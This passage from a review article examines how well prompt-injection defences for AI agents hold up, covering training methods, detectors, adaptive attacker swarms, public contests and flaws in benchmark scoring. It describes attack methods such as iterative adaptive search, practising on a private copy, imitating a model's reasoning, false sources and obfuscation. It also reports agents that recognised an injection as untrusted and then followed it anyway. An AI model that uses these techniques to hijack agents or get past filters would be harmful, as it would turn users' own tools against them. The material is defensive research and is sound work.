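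The harmless texts are better evidence of which cues the models react to. The StruQ version of Llama refused about 70% of them, whatever their subject. The SecAlign version refused 1 of 30 that used words such as "override" in everyday technical instructions, but 14 of 31 that used such words in a security context. Mistral with SecAlign refused 2 of 30 and 20 of 31. These models evidently reacted to how the text sounded, but we can't tell the effect of the subject from that of the words because there were no security texts without the trigger words. The overall rates are weak evidence of how common false alarms are, because the paper defines this group as texts that an untrained model accepts and a defended one refuses.

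### Detectors and defended models

DataSentinel, a model fine-tuned to flag inputs containing an injection, shows the clearest failure on altered attacks. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) found that it missed none of the attacks in the benchmark it came with, but missed 66.7% in an extended version with new techniques and inputs that combine several tasks, and 48.8% in AgentDojo. It clearly failed on the extended benchmark, but the exact miss rate is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by difficulty shows rates of 0%, 55% and 28%, which cannot average to 66.7%.

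A detector's failure doesn't show that a defended model would fail on the same attacks. The detector only has to classify whether an input contains an injection, so it can rely on any wording that separates inputs with injections from those without them in training. A defended model has to complete the user's task, which it can do without identifying the injection, and it can also identify the injection but still follow it.

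Wang and colleagues' own detector uses a form of relevance judgement. An ordinary language model summarises the system prompt and the incoming text as short task descriptions and decides whether the tasks are related. With GPT-5 mini, this method missed under 0.1% of attacks in the extended benchmark and 3.4% in AgentDojo. It needed no special training, which suggests that relevance can be a more stable signal than wording. But the detectors being compared also use different underlying models, and GPT-5 mini may be better at detecting attacks.

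Relevance is also a limited signal. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the cheapest hotel and an attacker who wants the agent to book the most expensive one. The two tasks are closely related, so a check on the subject alone will miss the attack.

### Checking the action against the request

He and colleagues respond to the problem of cues by changing what the model examines. An attacker can reword an injection indefinitely but can't alter the user's request. ReTA therefore trains an agent to write out two checks before each action:

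1. Does the latest tool output try to redirect the agent away from the user's task?
2. Do the planned tool calls follow from the user's request alone, whatever instructions the tool outputs contain?

In the pilot experiment with Qwen3-4B, the researchers added this reasoning to ordinary fine-tuning on attacks. The static column averages five families of attack, and the adaptive column shows results for genetic search. All figures are percentages.

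| Training | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Utility under static attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 57.5 | 44.5 | 61.9 |
| Fine-tuning on attacks | 19.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 4.19 | 27.5 | 51.2 | 54.6 |

The improvement against static attacks is large. The adaptive result is much less certain because that test had only 40 cases, and the difference was 11 successful attacks versus 16. Benign utility rose by 5.1 points, or five tasks out of 97, but remained below the untrained model's.

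The best evidence that the reasoning improved the model's judgement of relevance is that the agent completed more of its users' tasks, both with and without an attack. If the reasoning had only made the agent more suspicious, the agent should have completed fewer. In the later PIPETTE study, adding similar checks together with token feedback also raised benign utility.

But the experiment can't rule out that the agent learned a better cue for spotting injections, because the first check is itself a search for them. In the sample reasoning that He and colleagues print, the agent notices a bank transaction with a suspicious subject line and calls it an attack. Under the second check, it considers whether that text might be legitimate. It never derives its next action from the user's request. Training one agent with only the first check and another with only the second would separate the two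 explanations, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

The paper also reports exactly the same static attack success (4.19%) and utility under attack (51.2%) for a version of the agent trained on varied attacks without the reasoning checks. Unless one of the two rows of results is a copying error, training on varied attacks can protect against static attacks as well as the reasoning does.

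The full ReTA method combines the reasoning with varied attacks and reinforcement learning. Its protection carried over to static attacks in two benchmarks with different tasks and tools. Attack success fell from 55.4% to 0.1% on InjecAgent and from 58.6% to 9.1% on Agent Security Bench. With Meta-SecAlign, the rates were 4.2% and 16.2%. A model that had memorised the wording of its training attacks would be unlikely to do this well, but these results don't isolate the contribution of the reasoning.

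In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that an injected task was untrusted and then carried it out, so correct reasoning did not guarantee correct action. Hong and colleagues saw the same mismatch in Llama 3.1 8B. In other runs, the ReTA agent needed information from a tool output to complete the user's task but rejected it because of where it came from. The training therefore did not always teach the agent to ignore an injection and still use the text around it.

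### Who the model thinks is speaking

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model obeys an injection because it mistakes the source or because it ignores the source. Ye and colleagues looked for the answer in the models' internal activations. They took ordinary web text and placed the same passages under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from a model's activations. For each token *t*, the probe gives

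userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the vector that represents the token inside the model. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

The probes estimated userness, the probability that text came from a user, in real conversations processed by four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Moving user-written text into tool messages should have reduced its userness to nearly zero, but it stayed at 76% to 88%, and the probability of the tool label never exceeded 20%. In these models, the style of the text influenced how the model represented its source more than the label did.

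This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues presented the same harmful command to an agent in 212 framings, over 1,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Because the command never changed, recognition of a forbidden command can't explain the difference. The framings could have differed in other ways that affected success, but userness predicted success even among framings that claimed the same source.

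In a separate experiment that changed the wording directly, six OpenAI models reacted far more to wording than to content. The attack text imitated a model's private reasoning and argued that a harmful request was acceptable. It succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when another model restated the same argument in ordinary language. In the imitated style, absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

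Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences depend on memorised attacks, not on the text's true source. Their evidence supports this for general models, but they did not probe any model trained with StruQ, SecAlign or ReTA. Meta-SecAlign's strong results on unfamiliar tool outputs suggest that such training may make models rely more on the labels. Probing a model before and after training would test this. If the trained model no longer represented user-style text in tool outputs as user text, it would have learned to use the label. If it still did but attacks failed, it would have learned to recognise the attacks or to reject them in some other way.

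Role confusion is also a problem for ReTA's second check, which tests whether an action follows from the user's request. If the model mistakes an injected command for part of that request, the attacker's action passes the check.

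## Does the protection hold against attackers who adapt?

Off-topic search results don't change in response to a model's training, so if training cuts the share that mislead the model from 10% to 0.1%, users see about a hundredth as many of these errors. An attacker adapts by searching for text that still misleads the model, and needs to find only one example.

For natural clutter, a developer cares about an average:

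average error = mean of error(*f*(*x* + *d*)), with *d* drawn from what the search engine returns

For an attacker with unlimited attempts, the developer has to care about the worst case:

worst-case error = maximum of error(*f*(*x* + *d*)), over every *d* that the attacker can write

Distractor-augmented fine-tuning lowers a model's average error on the training distractors. If real clutter resembles those distractors, the average error on real clutter should fall too. But the training doesn't necessarily lower the maximum error across all possible texts, because texts that the generator never produces don't contribute to the training loss. An attacker can't try every possible text, so the remaining protection depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and how much of the result the attacker can see.

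### A 1% chance, repeated

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has just under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 96% chance in 320. If training lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the chance of success within 100 attempts falls from 63% to 9.5%, and the attacker needs 693 attempts instead of 69 for an even chance. On this arithmetic, training makes a successful attack take about ten times as many attempts but doesn't prevent it.

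Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who keeps sending nearly the same text will mostly get the same result. A 1% success rate could even mean that the attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never works in the others, in which case repeating it gains the attacker nothing.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts does better than the formula predicts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), using an automated attacker on 100 scenarios. When the attacker had no record of what had worked in other scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could reuse its earlier successes, the model withstood 150 queries in only 5%.

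Someone who plants an injection on a web page usually can't see how a stranger's agent reacts to it, but can often open an account with the same model, practise there, and plant only the version that worked. The single message that reaches the victim may be the result of hundreds of attempts. A company that hosts a model can look for accounts that behave this way, but nobody can monitor attempts on a downloaded copy.

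### Twelve defences, one result

In an October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The attackers' access ranged from the model's full weights to its written output alone. The study assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, regardless of how much computation that took.

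| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automatic search | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
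| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens the text | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are designed to stop jailbreaks, and the others to stop prompt injection. The researchers tested each defence on its own benchmark where they could, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

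Meta-SecAlign shows the gap between static and adaptive attacks most clearly. AgentDojo's static attacks had a 2% success rate against it, while the adaptive search reached 96% in the same environment. Its training transferred well to changed wording or position (level 2) and to another generator or task (level 3), but failed against an attacker who adapts (level 5).

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That is right for an attacker with very large resources, but the two percentages measure different things, because the 2% comes from attacks written in advance and the 96% from a search that could try again after each failure. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 87% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the failures. To find out whether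 the training made attacks harder, researchers would have to compare how many attempts attackers needed with and without it, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider the effort an attack takes.

The success rates measured for automated attacks may also be too low. More than 500 people attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A crowd has far more attempts and ideas than one search program, but the attackers that a popular product attracts may have that advantage too.

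The paper attributes the failure of the trained defences to fixed sets of training attacks. In image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks throughout, and only against the kind of attack it searched for. OpenAI's self-play between GPT-Red and its defenders applies the same idea to language models.

### Gemini before and after the attackers adapted

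Google DeepMind had found a similar gap in its own product a few months earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that contain attacks. It lowered the success rate of existing attacks from 92% to 18%. But when attackers adapted to the fine-tuned model, with about 2,160 queries, their success rate reached 94.6% in a calendar scenario and 53.6% in an email scenario.

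In the calendar scenario, almost all the apparent protection disappeared. In the email scenario, the attackers still failed nearly half the time, so the training may have helped there. Two scenarios are too few to explain the difference, but they show that a single robustness figure for a whole model can be misleading.

The fall from 92% to 18% is also a weak measure of what the training achieved. Attacks tuned to one version of a model tend to work less well on the next, so almost any further training might have stopped some of them.

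Adding a warning lowered attack success in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%, a much larger change than the training produced by itself. This seems to conflict with the results for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which also change the prompt. The two studies used different attackers and tasks, so the warning might also have failed against the attackers Nasr and colleagues used. The fine-tuning might also have made Gemini more responsive to warnings. In either case, the 6.2% reflects the training and the warning together.

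### Synthetic training against a new attacker

None of these figures shows how a model would have done against the same adaptive attacker without the training. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) made that comparison on five reasoning models. The training data were synthetic and very simple, consisting of 500 injections built by SecAlign's recipe and 500 ordinary requests.

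They compared two ways of training a model to respond to an input containing an injection as it would to the clean input. In output-level training, the model learns to write the answer the original model gave to the clean input. This is close to a supervised version of SecAlign. For a reasoning model, the target includes the whole chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens.

Activation Consistency Training works on the model's internal vectors instead. The clean and altered inputs usually end with the same six or so tokens, which close the user's message and open the reply. The training makes the vectors at those positions match:

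loss = sum over layers ℓ and shared positions *t* of ‖*h*(*x* + *d*)[ℓ, *t*] − *h*₀(*x*)[ℓ, *t*]‖²

Here *h* is the vector in the model being trained and *h*₀ is the vector in the original model. If the loss reached zero, the model would begin its reply in the same state at those positions as if the injection were absent. But it could still attend to the injection while writing the reply, so zero loss would not guarantee protection.

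For the adaptive test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new attack model against each version of each target. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models. Against gpt-oss-20b, they succeeded 57.4% of the time after output-level training and 37.0% after Activation Consistency Training. The training therefore still helped against attackers that had adapted to it, even though every training injection was simple and static. This is the best evidence that synthetic training can provide some protection at level 5.

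A developer who saw only the static tests would have chosen output-level training over Activation Consistency Training. On OPI, the set of injections in traditional language tasks, static attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 4.4% of the time after output-level training and 29.6% after Activation Consistency Training. Output-level training may have fitted the pattern of the training attacks more closely, helping against similar attacks but leaving more weaknesses for an adaptive attacker to find.

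Protection also varied across models. Both methods cut the success rate of static attacks on Gemma-4-E4B-it to nearly zero, but neither protected it against the adaptive attacker. Output-level training resisted the adaptive attacker better than Activation Consistency Training only on Phi-4-reasoning, where the model also lost much of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. On the other models, Activation Consistency Training generally reduced accuracy slightly more than output-level training did.

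These were single requests without tools, and the attacker's goal was always to make the model print a fixed phrase. In Nasr and colleagues' test of StruQ, an attack with a similar goal succeeded in every case. An attack model trained by reinforcement learning can also settle on a few strategies, as PISmith and RL-Hammer did, so a more inventive attacker might do better than 37%.

### The most robust models in late 2026

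Current commercial models resist far more attacks than these research models. Their developers now have to look harder for attacks that work, partly because they are running out of human-written ones.

In March 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). At least one attack succeeded against every model. The full account (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

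With so many attempts, a model with no failures would have been surprising. If the contestants spread their attacks evenly, each model faced about 21,000. If each attack had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a model would have had an 88% chance of failing at least once.

By autumn, fewer than 1% of the contest's attacks worked when researchers reused them on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Reused attacks are static, so this is a level 3 result. The researchers wanted to know whether developers had solved the problem.

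The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools from two unrelated areas, such as tutoring and health tracking. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular set of vital signs. The attacker can write text only in the result of the last tool the agent uses for the user's task. An attack succeeds only if the agent's next action is the tool call the attacker wants, with almost exactly the right details.

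The attacker's goals are deliberately harmless, because a model can refuse to wire money to a stranger when it recognises the danger, even if it would follow the same injection for a less alarming purpose. Chen and colleagues' tests are consistent with this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro obeyed many harmless injections.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared what they learned and could query the defended model 320 times in total. They saw what the model did but not its private reasoning. Google switched off its own models' external safeguards. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which no attempt succeeded.

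| Defended model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 queries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more robust than the rest, but its resistance falls as the attacker makes more queries and shows no sign of levelling off. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios in the first 150 queries and in another 21 in the next 170. If every query had the same independent chance of success, the result at 150 queries would predict 74% resistance at 320. The measured 66% is lower, as we would expect if the attacker learns, although with only 100 scenarios the difference could be due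 to chance. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 10%, which matches the measured value. The 66% for Gemini 4 Argon applies only to a budget of 320 queries, and a larger budget could lower it.

The choice of attacker matters as much as the budget. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by any of the three Flash models at 150 queries, so a study with only those attackers would have reported perfect robustness. PIPETTE's low rates may also overstate robustness, because they too came from weak attackers. When an attacker based on Gemini 3.8 Flash could see Argon's private reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%.

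Kurakin and colleagues warn that models become better attackers as they become more capable. In their results, the three Flash models are about equally good attackers, and nearly all of the improvement comes between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Their figures also suggest that defence has kept up with attack so far, at least when the attacker is limited to 150 queries. When each Gemini model attacks itself with that budget, the resistance rates from oldest to newest are 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%.

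These results can't be compared with the 2025 calendar and email figures to measure progress, because the tasks, attackers and budgets all changed. They also don't show how much of Argon's robustness came from injection training, let alone from synthetic examples, because the four Gemini models also differ in general ability.

The published comparison for Claude is between Opus 5.5 and its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the improvement over Opus 5 appears to come from the model itself. Comparing Claude with Gemini would require the same attacker's success rates against both at a stated number of attempts. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

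### What filters and permissions add

People rarely use these products without safeguards around the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates model training from safeguards applied while the model runs. Training affects how the model responds to an injection that reaches it. A filter is meant to block the injection before it reaches the model or the harmful action before it takes effect, and permissions limit what the agent can do even after an attacker hijacks it.

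Adding a filter multiplies down the failure rate only if the filter and the model fail independently. If 34% of attacks get past the model and a filter misses 10% of attacks, the combined rate would then be 3.4%. An adaptive attacker looks for text that gets past both, so the combined rate can be higher. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers got past both the filter and the model more than 90% of the time for three of the four filters tested, and combining several filters did not stop them. Those attackers could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider normally can't. The researchers still recommend filters as an inexpensive way to block unsophisticated attacks.

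Kurakin and colleagues also ran a small test on a model with its outside safeguards switched on. They attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using a weaker attacker with about 25 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 6 (7.5%). The strongest attacker had succeeded against the same model without safeguards in 99 of the 100 new scenarios. The whole difference can't be attributed to the safeguards, because the strongest attacker also had many more queries and AgentDojo's openly harmful goals are easier to recognise. Running the same attack on the same scenarios with and without the safeguards would show how much they contribute.

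Permissions work differently because they don't depend on recognising an attack. If an agent that summarises an inbox has no tool for sending mail, no injection can make it send any, however many times an attacker tries. The restriction also removes useful functions, such as replying to mail. As a compromise, a developer can require the user to confirm certain actions, such as payments, but this relies on the user checking each request carefully.

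Checking permissions one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. Kurakin and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine for an administrator but together can amount to a ransomware attack. This is one reason they consider harmless attacker goals relevant to security. They recommend that developers not rely on training alone. Google takes the same position in an April 2026 post about Workspace, which describes several layers of defence around the model. Google also keeps searching for new attacks because, it says, prompt injection can't be solved once and for all.

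## Do the benchmarks measure transfer?

A test of transfer can overstate or understate the protection that training gives. If the trained model breaks down on the test for an unrelated reason, the results will show protection that doesn't exist. The results will show no gain, whatever the model learned, if the test attacks already fail against the untrained model.

### Broken output that counts as safety

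InjecAgent gives an agent a session in which a tool has just returned an injection, then checks whether the agent's next action is the one the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues reported that Meta-SecAlign training cut attack success on this test from 53.8% to 0.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 100 cases and found that 90% to 95% of the trained model's replies were unusable.

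The agent must write its next action in a fixed text format. A program classifies each reply as a successful attack, a failed attack or invalid, and the usual score counts invalid replies as failed attacks. The table shows a version of the test that omits the reminder of the user's task that Chen and colleagues normally include.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Invalid reply | Success rate, all cases | Success rate, valid replies only |
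|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 46 | 37 | 17 | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| With Meta-SecAlign training | 1 | 4 | 95 | 1.0% | 20.0% |

Over all cases, training seems to have removed 98% of the successful attacks. Without the invalid replies, the trained model's attack success rate is one in five, or 20%, and the reduction is 64%. But five valid replies are far too few for an estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.5% to 72%.

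A larger run with the reminder is more informative. The trained model gave 46 valid replies in 510 cases, and none of them obeyed the attacker, while the untrained model obeyed in 73 of 400 valid replies. If training had made no difference, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in 46 replies would be about 1 in 10,000. So the training probably protected the model, unless the few cases it answered validly were the ones where the attack was easiest to resist.

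Most of the invalid replies only repeated the user's tool call. When Shilov and colleagues let the models call tools normally, the attack success rate was 16% before training and 5% after. That gain is much smaller than the original figures suggest. Shilov and colleagues did not repeat the test on Qwen3.6-27B, which had given the clearest evidence of transfer in Chen and colleagues' study.

The AgentDojo results are more reliable because AgentDojo also counts completed tasks. In Shilov and colleagues' own run, Meta-SecAlign training cut attack success on AgentDojo from 23.1% to 2.1% and raised utility under attack from 36.2% to 63.9%. A model that had merely stopped working could not have raised its utility. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion, a flaw that Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out in *Indirect Prompt Injections*.

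Even a utility score covers only the prompt formats in the test. On grade-school maths problems with no worked example in the prompt, the trained Llama model scored 92.2% and the untrained model 93.0%. With one worked example, the trained model scored 2.0% and the untrained model 93.7%. The trained model often answered a worked example instead of the final question. Neither AgentDojo nor the test without examples would detect this fault.

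### Two to four classes out of six

The benchmarks also contain few kinds of attack. *SoK* classified the benchmarks' injection templates using its PIAtlas categories. The table gives the percentage of templates in each category, and a template can be in several. LLMail-Inject was a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and revised their emails in response to its defences.

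| Source | Instruction manipulation | False source | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Invented scenario | Forced output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPI | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| LLMail-Inject | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

StruQ and SecAlign train on attack types that also appear in OPI. A good result on InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench therefore shows transfer to new tools and tasks, but little transfer to new classes of attack. AgentDojo is a somewhat harder test because most of its templates add social engineering, mainly by posing as the user. LLMON's low attack rates come from OPI and Agent Security Bench, so they cover only two classes.

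Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attacker who uses only class *c*. If *C* is the set of all classes and *S* is the set that a benchmark tests, then

minimum of *R*(*c*) over *S* ≥ minimum of *R*(*c*) over *C*

A model's worst-case survival is its lowest survival rate across attack classes, so adding a class to a benchmark can lower the figure but never raise it. Suppose a model survives instruction manipulation in 95% of scenarios, false sources in 90% and obfuscation in 60%. A benchmark with only the first two classes would put worst-case survival at 90%. The true figure is at most 60%, because survival in untested classes could be lower still.

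Testing each attack class separately can still overstate robustness, because an attacker can choose a different class for each scenario. If one class succeeds in three of ten scenarios and another succeeds in three different ones, the model resists each class alone in 70% of scenarios but resists both in only 40%.

An attacker that can use any technique won't necessarily find the best one. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36% when it had to use one kind of false source. The unrestricted attacker could have used that kind of source too, so it evidently missed some of its best options.

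Missing attack classes may matter less for ordinary incidents. *SoK* examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks and found that none used more than three classes, and only one used obfuscation in its main form. But obfuscation appeared in 69% of a sample of templates from the LLMail-Inject contest, compared with 5% of templates from the other sources. Attackers may use obfuscation more when they face an active defence, although the contest also differed from the benchmarks in its tasks and participants.

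Sorting attacks by how the text is constructed leaves out other differences. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares benchmarks on nine dimensions and includes StepJack, which splits one attack across several documents that are harmless until the agent reads them together.

### Attacks that have gone stale

Static attacks also become less useful as models and defences improve. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces AgentDojo's fixed attack text with an adaptive search. A language model reads the best attempts so far and their scores, suggests why they failed and writes a new one. The search runs for six rounds per target, and its only feedback is how often each attempt succeeded.

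PIGuard, a detector that screens tool outputs, blocked every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without PIGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard again blocked every static attack, but 4.6% of AutoDojo's succeeded. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half.

The static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any added defence, so almost any defence would have looked nearly perfect. The results from Ma and colleagues show that a low success rate for static attacks is little evidence that a defence works. They don't show how well fine-tuning against injections transfers, because none of the ten defences tested was a model fine-tuned in this way.

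A benchmark's score also depends on its mix of tasks. On GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user's request specified the whole action, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second situation, an attacker can write the injection as an ordinary item on a to-do list.

Outdated attacks can also hide a real improvement. Shilov and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on SecAlign's synthetic examples separately with SecAlign's own fine-tuning and with Heads of Security, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of gates that control how much each attention head attends to trusted and untrusted text. The table shows the percentage of 100 InjecAgent cases in which the attack succeeded. The adaptive row gives the success rate of the best of four attack models trained with RL-Hammer.

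| Attack | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 97 | 85 | 10 |

The static test shows no benefit from either method because the untrained model already resisted every attack. Against the adaptive attackers, Heads of Security lowered the attack success rate by 87 points after training on simple synthetic examples. SecAlign lowered it by only 12 points with the same examples, so transfer depends on the method as well as the data.

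Measuring how much computation an attacker needs avoids the problem of success rates stuck near 0% or 100%. Shilov and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the models' weights and recorded how much computation it needed to succeed in half of a set of AgentDojo cases. It needed about 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ operations against both the undefended model and the SecAlign version, and about 6 × 10¹⁶ against Heads of Security. SecAlign training therefore barely increased the computation this attacker needed.

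### Faults in the scoring

Some benchmarks also score the agent's actions wrongly. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo tasks in which the injection replaces information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill it has to pay, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the injection. Another task checks that a colleague's inbox contains exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and one extra fails. Correcting faults like these raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% without any change to the model. Scores on the uncorrected benchmark can therefore understate a trained agent's gains.

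Agent Security Bench has a different fault. After the agent chooses its tools, the benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the selection and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped adding it, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. A large reduction in attack success on the original benchmark may therefore partly reflect the addition of this tool.

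The benchmark can also overstate the remaining risk. Some of the attacker's tools do something harmless, so an agent may use one without following a malicious instruction. This may account for some of the 9.1% attack success rate that remained after ReTA training.

### Retrieval noise made by the experimenter

Tests with irrelevant documents have similar problems. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its tests as natural retrieval noise, but the researchers created the noise by inserting random irrelevant documents into search results. Their method requires no training and adjusts how strongly the model favours retrieved text over its own memory as it writes. With 50% random documents, accuracy fell by 5.7 points with the method and by 12.8 points without it.

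This test is closer to level 3 (another generator or task) than level 4 (naturally collected clutter), because the wrong passages a real retriever returns usually resemble the question. So the results may be weak evidence of how models handle ordinary search errors.

Even the effect of random documents can depend on the test settings. *The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding them sometimes improved a model's answers. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result with the original settings, then changed them in stages. The table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy, in per cent, when the document containing the answer was placed closest to the question.

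| Test settings | That document only | With 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, at most 15 tokens | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat format added | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Instruction also revised | 87.0 | 85.1 |

The same number of random documents seems to raise the score by 53 points, lower it by 32 or make almost no difference, depending on the settings. Under the original settings, the model often wrote placeholder text instead of an answer. With the chat format, the 15-token limit cut many answers short, more often when there were more documents.

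Mazuryk and colleagues did not train any models, but fine-tuning could produce the same illusion. A model that learned only to give short answers in the right form might gain more than 50 points under the original settings without getting any better at ignoring documents. This may have happened with Ding and colleagues' Llama 2 model. Researchers should therefore check that the untrained model gives usable answers before they measure any gain.

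### Contests and live websites

In public contests, many competitors write the attacks instead of the benchmark's author. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 8,648 attacks, or 3.2%, succeeded across 41 scenarios in the Gray Swan contest. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

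These results show how well whole models resist attackers who adapt (level 5). They don't show what injection training contributed, because the models differ in many other ways. A contest could measure this if the organisers randomly assigned contestants to versions of one model with or without the training.

Researchers can also reuse contest entries as a static test at level 3. When Shilov and colleagues did this with emails from LLMail-Inject, attack success against Llama 3.3 70B rose from 2.1% before Meta-SecAlign training to 12.7% after it. The same training had worked well on AgentDojo.

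The user asked only for a summary, but the trained model called a tool in about 30% of its replies. It often invented the recipient and message, and sometimes used the details the attacker wanted, so it had not necessarily become more likely to follow instructions in emails. SecAlign training improved gpt-oss-20b's resistance to these emails, but the Llama result shows that a model can improve on a standard benchmark while getting worse on text written by real attackers.

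Live websites show what injections an agent might meet outside a contest. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Across the crawl and two other sources, they found 15,387 injections. Many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or detect automated visitors, while others promoted a person or product.

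False alarms matter when injections are this rare. If an agent read pages at random, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for every page with a known injection. Agents don't choose pages at random, and the true number of injections is probably higher, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases and would have missed attacks with unfamiliar wording. The search method may also explain why 99% of the injections they found are direct instructions to the model to abandon its task.

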